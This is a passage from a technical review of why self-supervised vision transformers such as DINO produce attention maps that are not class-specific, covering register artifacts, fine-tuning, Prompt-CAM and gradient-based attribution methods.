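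### The same for every patch and the same for every class

Attention collapse and the lack of class sensitivity are easy to confuse because both produce a single object-shaped map. In collapse, the attention A_ij that patch i gives to patch j is nearly the same for every i. Attention lacks class sensitivity when the attention a_j that the class token gives to patch j is the same for every class c.

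Collapse results from training, and its severity varies from layer to layer. Masked reconstruction largely avoids it. The lack of class sensitivity is exact and applies after any kind of training, because the model computes attention before it scores the classes. In SimMIM, for example, patches have distinct maps, but with a linear head on the class token there would still be one attention map for all classes.

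A model that avoids collapse, such as MAE, doesn't provide a map of the evidence for "dog" either. Selecting a patch on the dog highlights the region around that patch. The map depends on which patch the user selects, and it would be the same if the classifier's classes were "indoors" and "outdoors". The user also has to know where the dog is before selecting a patch. In a collapsed model, a patch on the dog is likely to have much the same map as one on the cat or the sofa, so selecting it doesn't pick out the region around it.

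When attention collapses, the patches' own queries all favour the same keys, but queries trained separately for each class could still favour different keys and produce class-specific maps.

### A comparison with human gaze

One reason DINO's maps look natural to people may be that they highlight the places where people look. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, tested this resemblance with eye-tracking data. They trained 36 small transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers, half with labels and half with DINO. They showed each model a 77-second video of people, one frame at a time, and treated the brightest point of each head's class-token map as the head's gaze.

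They had recordings of 104 people watching the same video. For every pair of viewers or heads, they computed the distance between the two gaze points in each frame and took the median over time. They then used these distances to measure how far each head was from the typical human viewer, and kept the five closest heads of each model.

The heads of the 12-layer DINO models were the only group that did not differ significantly from adults with typical development (p = 0.10). The heads of label-trained models were much further from human gaze at every depth. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the gaze patterns are equal. The five heads compared were also a favourable selection from the 72 in a 12-layer model.

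In a second dataset, with 63 adults and 200 clips, the DINO models again matched human viewers closely for dramas with actors, but less closely for cartoons and least closely for nature films. Models trained directly on human gaze data matched the viewers closely for all three.

Yamamoto and colleagues then grouped 144 DINO heads from late-middle layers by the similarity of their maps. They found 24 heads that focused on faces, 92 that covered whole figures with sharp contours, and 28 that attended mainly to the background. The face heads were the closest to human gaze, but they focused on faces more, for a median of 92% of the time compared with 65% for the typical adults. In a clip of two boys talking, adults looked back and forth between them, while the face heads mostly stayed on one boy. The models received only still frames, so they couldn't use mouth or head movements.

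Some attention maps resemble human gaze more than the usual one does. In the 12-layer models, the typical head's attention was most similar to human gaze in layers 8 and 9 and became less similar towards the last layer. Averaging the heads would also mix attention to faces, figures and background.

Even a perfect match with human gaze wouldn't make an attention map class-sensitive. The resemblance could mislead users, who may assume that a network that attends to the regions they would look at also makes decisions the way they would.

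### Bright patches on empty background

Some bright patches in attention maps mark neither an object nor any visible evidence for a class. Darcet and colleagues traced them to unusually long vectors for some uniform background patches in the largest DINOv2 model. Most patch vectors in that model are shorter than 100, but a small, separate group is longer than 150. These outliers are more common near the edges of a picture than in the middle.

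The outliers appear around layer 15 of the model's 40 and only after about a third of training. Of six DINOv2 models of different sizes, only the three largest had them. DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, have them even at Base size, so human supervision doesn't prevent them. The original DINO doesn't have them. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers.

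An outlier token has lost much of the information about its own patch. A linear model could predict a patch's position from its token 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches, but only 22.8% for outliers. Reconstructing a patch's pixels from its token was also less accurate for outliers, with an error of 25.2 compared with 18.4 for ordinary patches. These results and the high classification accuracy of outlier tokens led Darcet and colleagues to propose that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole picture.

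In OpenCLIP, by contrast, a bright background patch may contribute almost nothing. Darcet and colleagues computed similarity maps from this model's queries, keys and values, and the artifacts were clearly visible for the queries and keys but absent for the values. They infer that the value matrix maps the outlying part of the artifact tokens to zero. If so, the attention weight a_j in the contribution a_j (w_c · v_j) can be large while that part of the token adds nothing to any class score. A bright background spot could therefore carry much class information in DINOv2 and very little in OpenCLIP, even though it looks the same in both attention maps.

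The scattered spots that Walmer and colleagues saw may be the same phenomenon. They too appeared in label-trained and caption-trained models of Base size, from the middle layers onwards. Nozawa and colleagues averaged the maps of DeiT-III, CLIP and DINOv2 over the ImageNet validation set, found bright spots in all three, and identified them as the artifacts that Darcet and colleagues had described. The connection is plausible but untested for the models Walmer and colleagues studied, because they didn't measure the length of the vectors.

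*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes earlier work on a similar effect in language models, where tokens with very long vectors, called "attention sinks", receive far more attention than their content seems to justify.

### Registers and cleaner maps

Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, to the input to give the models somewhere to store information. They retrained the models from scratch and discarded the registers at the output. The outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but they used four, which increased the compute needed to run the model by less than 2%.

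Registers hardly changed classification accuracy. With a linear head, the ImageNet accuracy of a Large DINOv2 model rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and that of DeiT-III stayed at 84.7%. Registers had a much larger effect on finding objects without labels. Darcet and colleagues tested this with LOST, a program that uses similarities between patches to draw a box around an object. The table gives the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures in which this box overlapped an annotated one by more than half.

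| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |

Registers didn't improve OpenCLIP's result, probably because the test used its value vectors, which were already free of artifacts. The original DINO, which has no registers, scored 61.9% in an earlier study, so DINOv2 with registers came close to its predecessor's score but didn't exceed it.

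Registers move the stored information without removing it. On an aircraft dataset, a classifier trained on a single outlier token reached 73.3% accuracy. A model with one register had no outliers left, and a classifier trained on that register reached 71.1%. The class token can still attend to the registers, but the attention map doesn't show them.

A clean map is therefore not necessarily more faithful. Registers remove the suspicious background spots that a user could otherwise see, so the map can look perfect even when much of what the class token receives comes from tokens outside the image, as in Lappe and Giese's example from the largest DINOv2 model.

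Registers also don't always prevent artifacts. When Nozawa and colleagues trained a Large DINOv2 model with registers and added only their outside-focus loss, a bright patch appeared in the top left corner of the averaged attention maps. The model's score for finding objects with LOST fell from 58.6% to 42.0%, although the overlap between its attention map and objects in ImageNet images barely changed. The patch disappeared when they used both of their added losses.

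Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so later papers propose methods that need less. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* finds the neurons that create the long vectors and edits their activations while the model runs, which imitates the effect of registers in an existing model.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares architectures to re-examine how general the problem is. It treats the 2% of a model's tokens with the longest vectors as outliers. This rule is easy to apply to any model, but it labels tokens as outliers even when all the vectors have similar lengths, so the label alone doesn't show that a model has artifacts. The paper therefore also compares the similarity of these tokens with that of the rest. Darcet and colleagues could use a fixed length cutoff because the lengths in their DINOv2 model form two clearly separate groups.

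### Object information outside the class token's map

Even without artifacts, the class token's attention map may not be the best way to locate objects. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that the map often contains spurious activations because DINO trains the class token to summarise the whole image, including texture and context. They look for objects in the relations between patches instead.

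For each head in every layer, they measure how similar the patches' queries are to one another, then do the same for the keys and the values. They average the three results into one table of patch similarities per head, and cluster the heads into five groups so that heads with similar tables are together. Earlier work had found the strongest signs of objects in the last layer, so they choose the group with the most last-layer heads and call all the heads in it object-centric.

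They applied this to 4,000 photographs from COCO. The selected group regularly included heads from several earlier layers but rarely included four of the 12 heads in the last layer. An average over the last layer therefore mixes heads that separate objects from the background with heads that do something else. This fits well with the background heads that Yamamoto and colleagues found, although the two studies examined different layers and defined their groups differently.

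Rawlekar and colleagues tested the selection in TokenCut, a program that divides the patches into two groups and draws a box around one group. TokenCut normally compares the keys of all heads in the last layer. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the box overlapped an annotated box by more than half.

| Model and heads used | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, all last-layer heads | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
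| DINOv2, selected heads from all layers | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, all last-layer heads | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, selected last-layer heads | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| DINOv3, selected heads from all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

For DINOv3, leaving out the unsuitable last-layer heads helped a little, and adding heads from earlier layers helped more. This is good evidence that information about objects is spread across the network. It is weaker evidence about spurious activations, because the baseline was key similarity, not the class token's attention map. Rawlekar and colleagues rely on example images and earlier work for their argument about spurious activations.

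The table is also only indirect evidence about DINOv3's attention maps. DINOv3 does better than DINOv2 with the standard method, but the test concerns relations between patches, so a model could do well on it while its class token attends elsewhere. The scores are lower than those Darcet and colleagues obtained with LOST, but the two programs find objects differently, so this doesn't show that DINOv3 represents objects less well than DINOv2 with registers.

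Rawlekar and colleagues applied the same analysis to MAE and found object information in several of its layers too, but with much more noise. This complements Walmer and colleagues' finding that MAE's best heads outline objects about as well as DINO's. A layer's best head can fit objects well even if the other heads don't, and a method that combines many heads will include the others' noise.

Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates foreground from background but can't divide the foreground into individual objects. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, the ideal result is a single region that covers both animals. That region would also be less directly connected to the classifier than the attention map is, because a linear head takes only the class token as input. The method's regions come from similarities between patches, including similarities between queries,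 which the model doesn't use to compute the class token.

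## What labels change: fine-tuning and class-specific queries

Training a classifier on labels can change the attention map as well as the class scores, depending on which parameters the training updates.

Training only a linear head on a frozen backbone does not change the attention map. Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of two bird species, a Yellow-headed Blackbird and a Scott's Oriole. In a classifier with a linear head, one attention head highlights the tail, another highlights the bird's head, and others highlight the back, breast, legs or surroundings. They highlight much the same body parts for both species, regardless of which parts distinguish them.

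### Fine-tuning the backbone

Fine-tuning adjusts the query and key matrices to reduce errors in the class scores. In the simplified last layer, raising the attention score of patch j lowers the loss at the rate a_j (g · v_j − g · z), and the label now determines the direction g. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, g points along w_dog − w_cat for a photograph labelled "dog" and in the opposite direction for one labelled "cat".

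The table applies this to the earlier photograph of a dog and a cat on a sofa by a window. It leaves out a positive factor that depends on how confident the classifier already is.

| Patch | Attention | Change favoured by the label "dog" | Change favoured by the label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 | +2.52 | −2.52 |
| Cat | 0.4 | −2.28 | +2.28 |
| Sofa | 0.1 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Window | 0.1 | −0.07 | +0.07 |

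During training, the label moves attention towards the animal it names, but the trained network has to compute its map from the photograph alone. If similar photographs are sometimes labelled "dog" and sometimes "cat", these shifts in attention largely cancel out. If nearly all of them are labelled "dog", the network may learn to attend only to the dog, and its map will then outline the dog even when a user asks about "cat".

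Two copies of DINO fine-tuned for different tasks could produce different attention maps for the same photograph, but each copy still produces a single map for all its classes.

### How far attention moves

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning changes the entropy of the class token's attention, −Σ a_j log a_j, in Base-size CLIP models. Entropy is high when attention covers many patches evenly and low when it falls on a few. At the highest learning rate, fine-tuning on photographs of pet breeds changed the entropy of the first four layers by less than 1.8% but lowered that of the last layer by 18.5%. In most runs, nearly all of the change occurred in the second half of the network, which includes the layer people usually display.

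Whether attention narrowed or broadened depended on the task. Xia trained a model with 32-pixel patches in eight configurations, which differed in learning rate and training method. Attention in the later layers narrowed in all eight for pet breeds, but broadened in seven of the eight for satellite images of land use. Xia's explanation is that a breed depends on one animal, while land use shows in the texture of the whole image. If so, attention should broaden for a dataset of textures and narrow for traffic signs. In later runs, it broadened for textures in seven of eight configurations and narrowed for traffic signs in all eight. The contrast between pets and land use was weaker with 16-pixel patches, so it may partly depend on the model.

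These changes were often small. In the configurations with the best validation accuracy, training all the weights changed the entropy averaged over layers by −1.9% for pets and +1.0% for land use. The size of the change also depended on the training method. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026), an earlier study of 80 runs, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small additions to some of the weight matrices. At the study's highest learning rate, the last layer's entropy on pets fell by 20.3% with full fine-tuning and 11.5% with LoRA.

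Entropy measures how concentrated attention is but not where it falls. If all the attention moved from the dog to an equally large cat, the entropy could stay the same. The studies may therefore underestimate how much the maps changed. They also tested CLIP, whose original maps look quite different from DINO's.

For backbones trained without labels, the effect of fine-tuning on attention seems to depend on the pretraining method. Park and colleagues fine-tuned MoCo and SimMIM and found that their attention mostly kept its earlier character, except in SimMIM's later layers, where the maps of different patches became much more alike. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports a similar change in a SimMIM model with a Swin architecture. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, its heads resembled those of a model trained with labels from the start in how far they attended and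 how concentrated their attention was, although the heads of the last two layers remained more varied. This fits with the large gain in accuracy that masked-reconstruction models get from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may change a DINO backbone's attention less, because its class token already works well with a linear head.

### Good accuracy with attention that never saw a label

A classifier can learn new classes almost entirely by learning what each patch should contribute. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran each picture through a Large MAE model and copied its attention weights, for every head and layer, into a second, randomly initialized network. The second network learned its value matrices and other parameters from ImageNet labels, but it could not change the copied attention.

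| Training of the Large model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From random weights, with its own attention | 83.0% |
| With attention copied from MAE | 85.1% |
| With attention copied from a fine-tuned MAE | 85.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of MAE | 85.7% |

Attention weights learned by filling in missing patches recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points that separate ordinary fine-tuning from training from scratch. Weights adapted to the labels added another half a point. Li and colleagues conclude that adapting attention to the task is "helpful, but not crucial". They add that MAE had already trained on the same images, which may have made adaptation less necessary.

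The experiment copied both the class token's attention and the attention between patches, so it doesn't show how much the class token's final map matters on its own. The result may also hold only for some backbones. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) tests the method on 20 pretrained models from 11 families, including DINO, and disputes that it works in general. Still, for MAE at least, labels can greatly improve a classifier without moving its attention towards the evidence for each class.

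*Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) also supports this, using eye scans. The study fine-tuned only the last block of several backbones, with a separate module pooling the patches by learned weights. Accuracy rose most for the MAE backbones and less for the DINO and label-trained ones. The paper attributes the gains mainly to better patch vectors, rather than to a change in where the pooling module attended. The evidence for this is indirect, since the paper infers it from the pattern of scores.

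*CAMAL* (2026) presents a method that uses more detailed labels to supervise attention directly, training it to match segmentation masks. When the researchers removed pixels in order of attention, the model's confidence fell faster than with an earlier method of supervising attention. This supervision can make a map more faithful, but it doesn't make the map class-sensitive unless the model can also compute a different map for each class.

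### The lung scans

Brocki and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO model to classify lung nodules as benign or malignant. They used 854 small crops of CT scans, each showing a nodule, with 443 benign and 411 malignant. After trying different dropout rates and numbers of trainable layers, they reached an accuracy of 0.85 on a test set of about 128 crops.

The model's attention almost always fell on the nodule, whether the nodule was benign or malignant. A doctor might find this reassuring, since it suggests that the model doesn't rely on a mark at the edge of the scan. But the attention map doesn't show why the model chose either diagnosis. If one side of a nodule has a smooth edge, which lowers the malignancy score, and the other has a spiky edge, which raises it, both sides could be equally bright on the map.

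Attending to the nodule in both cases isn't a mistake in itself. With two classes, any evidence for "malignant" is evidence against "benign", so a good map of where the evidence lies could highlight the same areas for both. The attention map lacks the sign of each contribution, which the gradient-based maps in the same study provide.

The example is also weak evidence about what fine-tuning does to attention. Each crop contains little besides the nodule and surrounding tissue, so a backbone that attends to salient regions would probably have highlighted the nodule even without medical labels.

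### One query for each class

A model needs class-specific queries to produce a separate attention map for each class. Several designs had them before Prompt-CAM. MCTformer, published in 2022, replaces the single class token with one token per class and uses their attention to segment objects when the training images have only image-level labels. Query2Label also learns one query per class, to classify photographs that contain several kinds of object. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that both separate things that look very different, such as people and horses.

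INTR extended class-specific queries to similar species and introduced the shared scoring vector that Prompt-CAM uses. But INTR needs an encoder-decoder network pretrained to detect objects, and users typically have to fine-tune all of it. Prompt-CAM works with an ordinary vision transformer such as DINO and keeps the transformer's weights frozen.

In the main version of Prompt-CAM, the last layer receives one learned token for each class in addition to the patches and the ordinary class token. Every class token has its own query, so each head computes a separate set of attention weights for each class. If z_c is the output of the token for class c, the class score is

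s[c] = w · z_c

All classes share the vector w. Training adjusts w and the added tokens so that the correct class scores highest. It uses ordinary class labels, without annotations of where a bird's features are.

The earlier layers also receive as many learned tokens as there are classes. These tokens adapt the frozen network to the new task and don't belong to particular classes. For 200 bird species and a Base model, the method trains 200 tokens of length 768 in each of 12 layers. That is 1.84 million parameters, about 2% of the number in the backbone.

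Chowdhury and colleagues also tried adding the class-specific tokens earlier. Accuracy fell as these tokens passed through more layers, and their attention spread from small features to the whole bird and then to irrelevant areas. Patches in early layers contain little information that distinguishes species, and tokens added early also have to adapt the network.

### Why the shared vector matters

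In the simplified last layer, with α^c_j for the attention that class c's token gives to patch j, the score becomes

s[c] = Σ_j α^c_j (w · v_j)

Because w is shared, one class can outscore another in this layer only by attending to different patches.

Suppose that a picture of an oriole has four patches, with the following values:

| Patch | w · v_j | Attention of "oriole" | Contribution | Attention of "cowbird" | Contribution |
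|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wing | 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Head | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Background | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The model predicts "oriole" because the oriole token puts more attention on the belly than the other token does. Both tokens attend equally to the wing, so the wing doesn't affect the choice between them.

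The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows an example from Chowdhury and colleagues. On photographs of Baltimore Orioles, the two most important maps for "Baltimore Oriole" highlight the orange belly and the black wings. On the same photographs, the two for "Bronzed Cowbird" highlight the black wings and the head. Both species have black wings, but the cowbird has no orange belly. Unlike DINO's single map, these maps change with the class in question.

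These maps still show only one factor of each patch's contribution, the attention weight. A patch with a low w · v_j can be bright in the map for a class and yet make that class's score lower than it would be if the attention went to other patches. But because w · v_j is the same for every class, comparing two classes' maps at a given patch is more meaningful than it would be if each class had its own w_c.

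Adding tokens associated with classes doesn't make attention maps class-specific if the model doesn't use those tokens for scoring. *DA-VPT* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups similar classes into clusters and assigns a learned token to each cluster. Extra losses draw these tokens towards patches from images of their own classes and draw the ordinary class token towards the matching tokens. This can improve the information the class token gathers, but the linear head still computes every class's score from that one token, so the token's attention map is the same for every class.

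### From twelve maps to a few features

A Base model gives 12 maps for each class, one per head, and a user needs to know which ones matter. Chowdhury and colleagues rank them by a procedure they call blurring. They start with a correctly classified image and replace one head's attention map for the correct class with uniform weights, so that the head attends equally to all patches. They try this with each head in turn and recalculate the class score. The head whose blurring leaves the highest score is the least important, so they keep it blurred and repeat the process with the others. They stop when blurring any other head would change the prediction.

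For most species in CUB, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, about four heads were critical. For the cardinal, one of the top two heads marked the black pattern on the face and the other marked the red underside. The same heads tended to mark the same features across photographs of a species.

The ranking is useful but approximate. A blurred head still adds the average of all the patches' value vectors, so the procedure tests only whether it matters where the head attends. The procedure also removes heads one at a time, so when two heads duplicate each other, dropping one can make the other seem more important.

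In a more direct test, Chowdhury and colleagues removed the red wing spot from a photograph of a Red-winged Blackbird. The maps no longer highlighted that area, and the prediction changed to Bronzed Cowbird. This is good evidence that the spot influenced the prediction, although it is a single example.

The maps can also show what distinguishes similar species, a comparison Grad-CAM handled poorly. When the model is given only the tokens of the correct class and one alternative, it re-ranks its heads for that pair. When the alternative was a very similar blackbird, the important maps included the eye, which wasn't needed to distinguish the bird from a less similar species.

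Changing the set of classes also changes the maps. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate set of tokens for each level of a biological classification of fish. For one clownfish, the tokens that separate families attended to the tail and pelvic fin, while those that separate species attended to the pelvic fin and a double stripe.

### The cost in accuracy

Requiring classes to compete through attention makes the classifier less accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues expected this, and argue that a model must give up some capacity for its maps to be useful for studying fine differences. The table shows their results with DINO next to those from *CARE* (Wen, Shao and Lei, 2026), which compares Prompt-CAM with a linear head and its own method on a frozen DINOv2 model. All figures are percentages.

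| Dataset | DINO, linear head | DINO, Prompt-CAM | DINOv2, linear head | DINOv2, Prompt-CAM | DINOv2, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 78.6 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| Dog breeds | 82.4 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| Pet breeds | 92.4 | 87.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| Cars | – | – | 88.2 | 84.3 | 87.1 |

On an easier set of 525 bird species, Prompt-CAM with DINO lost less than a point (97.4% against 98.1%). The largest loss, 15.5 points, was on CUB with DINOv2. Replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised the linear head's accuracy on CUB by 11 points but Prompt-CAM's by only 2.2. The linear-head and Prompt-CAM results come from different teams, so the comparison is rough. Still, DINOv2 seems to contain information about bird species that a linear head can use but Prompt-CAM mostly can't. On dogs and pets, both methods gained about equally from the switch to DINOv2.

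Chowdhury and colleagues report that Prompt-CAM's maps are more faithful than Grad-CAM's. They deleted pixels from CUB images in order of importance, and in a second test added them to an empty image in the same order. With DINO, Prompt-CAM scored 0.09 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.61 for insertion, where higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.16 and 0.52. But Grad-CAM was applied to the linear head, not to Prompt-CAM. The two classifiers may respond differently to damaged images, so the scores don't compare the explanation methods alone. The tests also don't compare maps for right and wrong classes.

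Study participants also compared the maps with the features experts use to identify each species. They found 60% of these features in Prompt-CAM's maps, compared with 39% and 30% for two methods based on learned prototypes. This result supports using Prompt-CAM to find features a biologist would recognise, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

### Later methods

Giving a model one token per class doesn't guarantee that each token will attend to its own class. In *Know Your Attention Maps*, Hanna and Borth train a vision transformer with one token per class to segment images, using only image-level labels. They found that, without further measures, some maps had accurate shapes but belonged to the wrong classes, as the model confused "building", "sky" and "wall".

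To solve this, at each training step they randomly choose half of the tokens for classes that aren't in the image and set those tokens' outputs to zero. The model can't depend on, say, the "boat" token to recognise a street, because that token's output is often missing. They also add a register for general context and remove about two-thirds of the attention heads.

Masking the tokens raised the overlap with annotated objects from 71.6% to 72.7% on PASCAL VOC and from 41.9% to 43.2% on COCO. The scores listed for MCTformer are 71.9% and 42.0%. The gains are modest, but a correct outline with the wrong class counts as an error in this score, unlike in the pooled segmentation tests of DINO's maps.

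Wen and colleagues instead designed CARE to recover the accuracy that Prompt-CAM loses. During training, CARE adds a second classifier that uses information from three layers of DINOv2, and trains the Prompt-CAM part to imitate that classifier's scores. Two further losses make the attention heads' maps less alike and more concentrated. The second classifier isn't needed after training, so predictions and maps come from the class-specific tokens alone.

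On CUB, training Prompt-CAM to imitate the second classifier's scores raised accuracy from 74.1% to 78.3%, while the two attention losses without imitation lowered it to 73.4%. All the parts together gave 78.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. The effect on faithfulness was less clear. CARE improved on Prompt-CAM's insertion scores for birds, pets and dogs, but its deletion score was slightly worse for birds. The second classifier does not have to rely on small local features, so imitating it could raise accuracy without making the maps more faithful.

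### What the new maps explain

In the simplified layer, the shared vector prevents two classes that attend to exactly the same patches from getting different scores. The real layer does not strictly prevent this. Its residual connection adds each class's learned token directly to that class's output, and the small two-layer network then processes the token together with the attended values. Because the network is nonlinear, it can respond to the same values differently for different classes, so the difference between their scores could vary from picture to picture.

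Some evidence may also come from tokens that the map doesn't show. In the last layer, a class-specific token can attend to the ordinary class token, which has gathered information from the whole picture, but the map shows only attention to patches. Class-specific tokens can also attend to one another. In the main version of Prompt-CAM, they enter the last layer as the same learned vectors for every image, so they carry no evidence about a particular bird, although attention to them leaves less for the patches. When they enter at the first layer instead, they can pick up evidence from the image and pass it on.

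The patches are a further source of uncertainty, because earlier layers have mixed information between them. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured the effect of this mixing in classifiers that explain a decision by scoring separate parts of an image. Processing each part using only its own patches lowered accuracy on CUB by 33 to 82 points, depending on the method, and retraining under the same restriction recovered only some of the loss. In another test, when a part was covered with a uniform colour, the existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image.

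Tomczyk and colleagues did not test Prompt-CAM, whose shared vector may lead it to use more local information. But a highlighted patch on an oriole's belly could still contain information about the wings or the branch.

Even a perfectly faithful Prompt-CAM map would explain only the Prompt-CAM classifier. Suppose a museum already identifies birds using DINO with a linear head, and trains Prompt-CAM on the same labels to explain that classifier. Both classifiers use the same backbone weights, but Prompt-CAM's added tokens change the patch vectors, and the two calculate class scores differently. Their accuracies on CUB are 78.6% and 71.9%, so they must disagree on at least 6.7% of the test images. With DINOv2, the minimum is 15.5%. For those images, the Prompt-CAM map explains a different answer from the one the museum wants to understand. Even where the answers match, the two classifiers may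 have relied on different evidence.

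## Recovering the evidence for one class from the same model

A museum that identifies birds with DINO and a linear head can get a map for each species without training a second classifier. Both factors of a patch's contribution, the attention weight a_j and the head's response w_c · v_j, are available once the model has processed a picture. Attribution methods work back from one class score to the patches without changing any parameters, so their maps describe the classifier the museum uses.

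### Multiplying by the gradient

CDAM, the method that Brocki and colleagues proposed, gives patch i the following score for class c:

S_(i,c) = Σ_j T_ij · ∂f_c/∂T_ij

Here T_ij is component j of token i as it enters the last attention layer. The derivative measures how fast the class score rises as that component grows. Multiplying each component by its derivative and adding the products gives one signed number per patch.

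In the simplified last layer, the value vector v_i is a linear function of the token T_i, so the formula reduces to a_i (w_c · v_i) if we hold the attention weights fixed. For the photograph of the dog and the cat on the sofa, it gives the same signed contributions we calculated earlier, such as 2.0 for the dog patch and −0.4 for the cat patch in the "dog" map.

Brocki and colleagues got far better results when they took T after the layer's normalisation than before it. This is because doubling every component of a token doesn't change its normalised version, and in the last layer a patch affects the class token only through that version. Scaling the unnormalised token therefore leaves the class score unchanged, so the sum in the formula is zero for every patch, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that normalisation uses to prevent division by zero.

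CDAM can produce different maps for different outputs of a model even when the attention map always covers the same object. Brocki and colleagues trained a DINO-based model to estimate eight properties of lung nodules from CT scans. For margin sharpness, CDAM gave positive scores to the nodule's edge and negative scores to its body, but for diameter it gave the body positive scores.

### Grad-CAM has to choose a layer

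Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, whose last layer produces a grid of features with many channels. It computes the gradient of the class score at every grid position, averages it to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero:

α_k = average over positions of ∂f_c/∂A_k
map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

A vision transformer has no obvious grid to use. Its classification head takes only the class token as input, so the gradient is zero for every patch token output by the last layer. Chefer and colleagues got the best results by using the class token's attention weights in the last layer, treating each attention head as a channel. Other implementations use the patch tokens that enter the last layer.

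In the simplified layer, the result depends heavily on whether Grad-CAM is applied to the attention weights or to the tokens. With a single head, the gradient of the dog score with respect to a_j is w_dog · v_j, which averages 1.25 over the four patches. Grad-CAM on the attention weights therefore gives 1.25 times the attention map for "dog" and 1.0 times the same map for "cat". This method can give the two classes different patterns only if the model has several heads, which it can weight differently for each class. Grad-CAM on the tokens keeps the class-specific values but loses the attention weights, because averaging the gradient over positions leaves a quarter of w_c · v_j for each patch.

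The table compares the results, with "dog" before the slash and "cat" after it.

| Patch | Attention map | Grad-CAM on attention | Grad-CAM on tokens | Attention × gradient, positive part | CDAM, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 1.25 / 0 | 2.0 / 0 | 2.0 / −0.8 |
| Cat | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.6 | −0.4 / 1.6 |
| Sofa | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
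| Window | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Of the earlier methods Chefer and colleagues tested on real photographs with two objects, only Grad-CAM produced different maps for different classes, but they didn't find those maps convincing.

### Following attention through all the layers

Attention rollout uses every layer, whereas the methods so far use only the last. For each layer, it averages the attention tables of the heads and adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connection. It then multiplies the resulting matrices together, and the class token's row of the product is the map. Each patch's entry in that row is a sum over all routes from the patch to the class token, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

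Rollout gives an image the same map for every class, however many layers it covers, because it uses only attention weights, which don't depend on the class. It also ignores the value vectors, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer and colleagues note that contributions can add up to a high score when they should cancel. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) adds that rollout assumes information flows linearly and so ignores the nonlinear parts of the network.

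Chefer and colleagues kept the multiplication across layers but changed what goes into it:

1. They assign a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and 0 to all others.
2. They pass this relevance back through the network. Each layer divides it among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, keeping only positive contributions in layers with learned weights.
3. At every attention table, they multiply the relevance of each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight.
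4. They set negative products to zero, average the results over heads and add the identity matrix.
5. They multiply the matrices of all layers together and read off the class token's row, as in rollout.

Step 2 can produce very large relevance values at residual connections. For example, if two inputs of 100 and −99 add up to 1, dividing a relevance of 1 between them proportionally gives them 100 and −99. The total is right, but Chefer and colleagues rescale the individual values to keep them from becoming so large.

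They tested the method on a label-trained Base model by masking pixels from most to least relevant and tracking accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 34.1% for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. When they explained the labelled class instead of the predicted one, their method improved to 16.0%. Partial LRP stayed at 19.6%, although it too starts from the chosen class.

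In later work, Chefer and colleagues replaced the relevance in step 3 with the attention weight itself. Brocki and colleagues benchmarked this version. In the simplified layer, it gives the "positive part" column of the table. The cat is correctly dark in the "dog" map, but it looks as irrelevant as the window.

### Dividing up the score with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, aims for more than a ranking of patches. It starts with the class score and requires each layer to pass on the same total, so that the final map divides the score among the pixels. A linear layer with inputs x_i, weights W_ji and outputs z_j uses the rule

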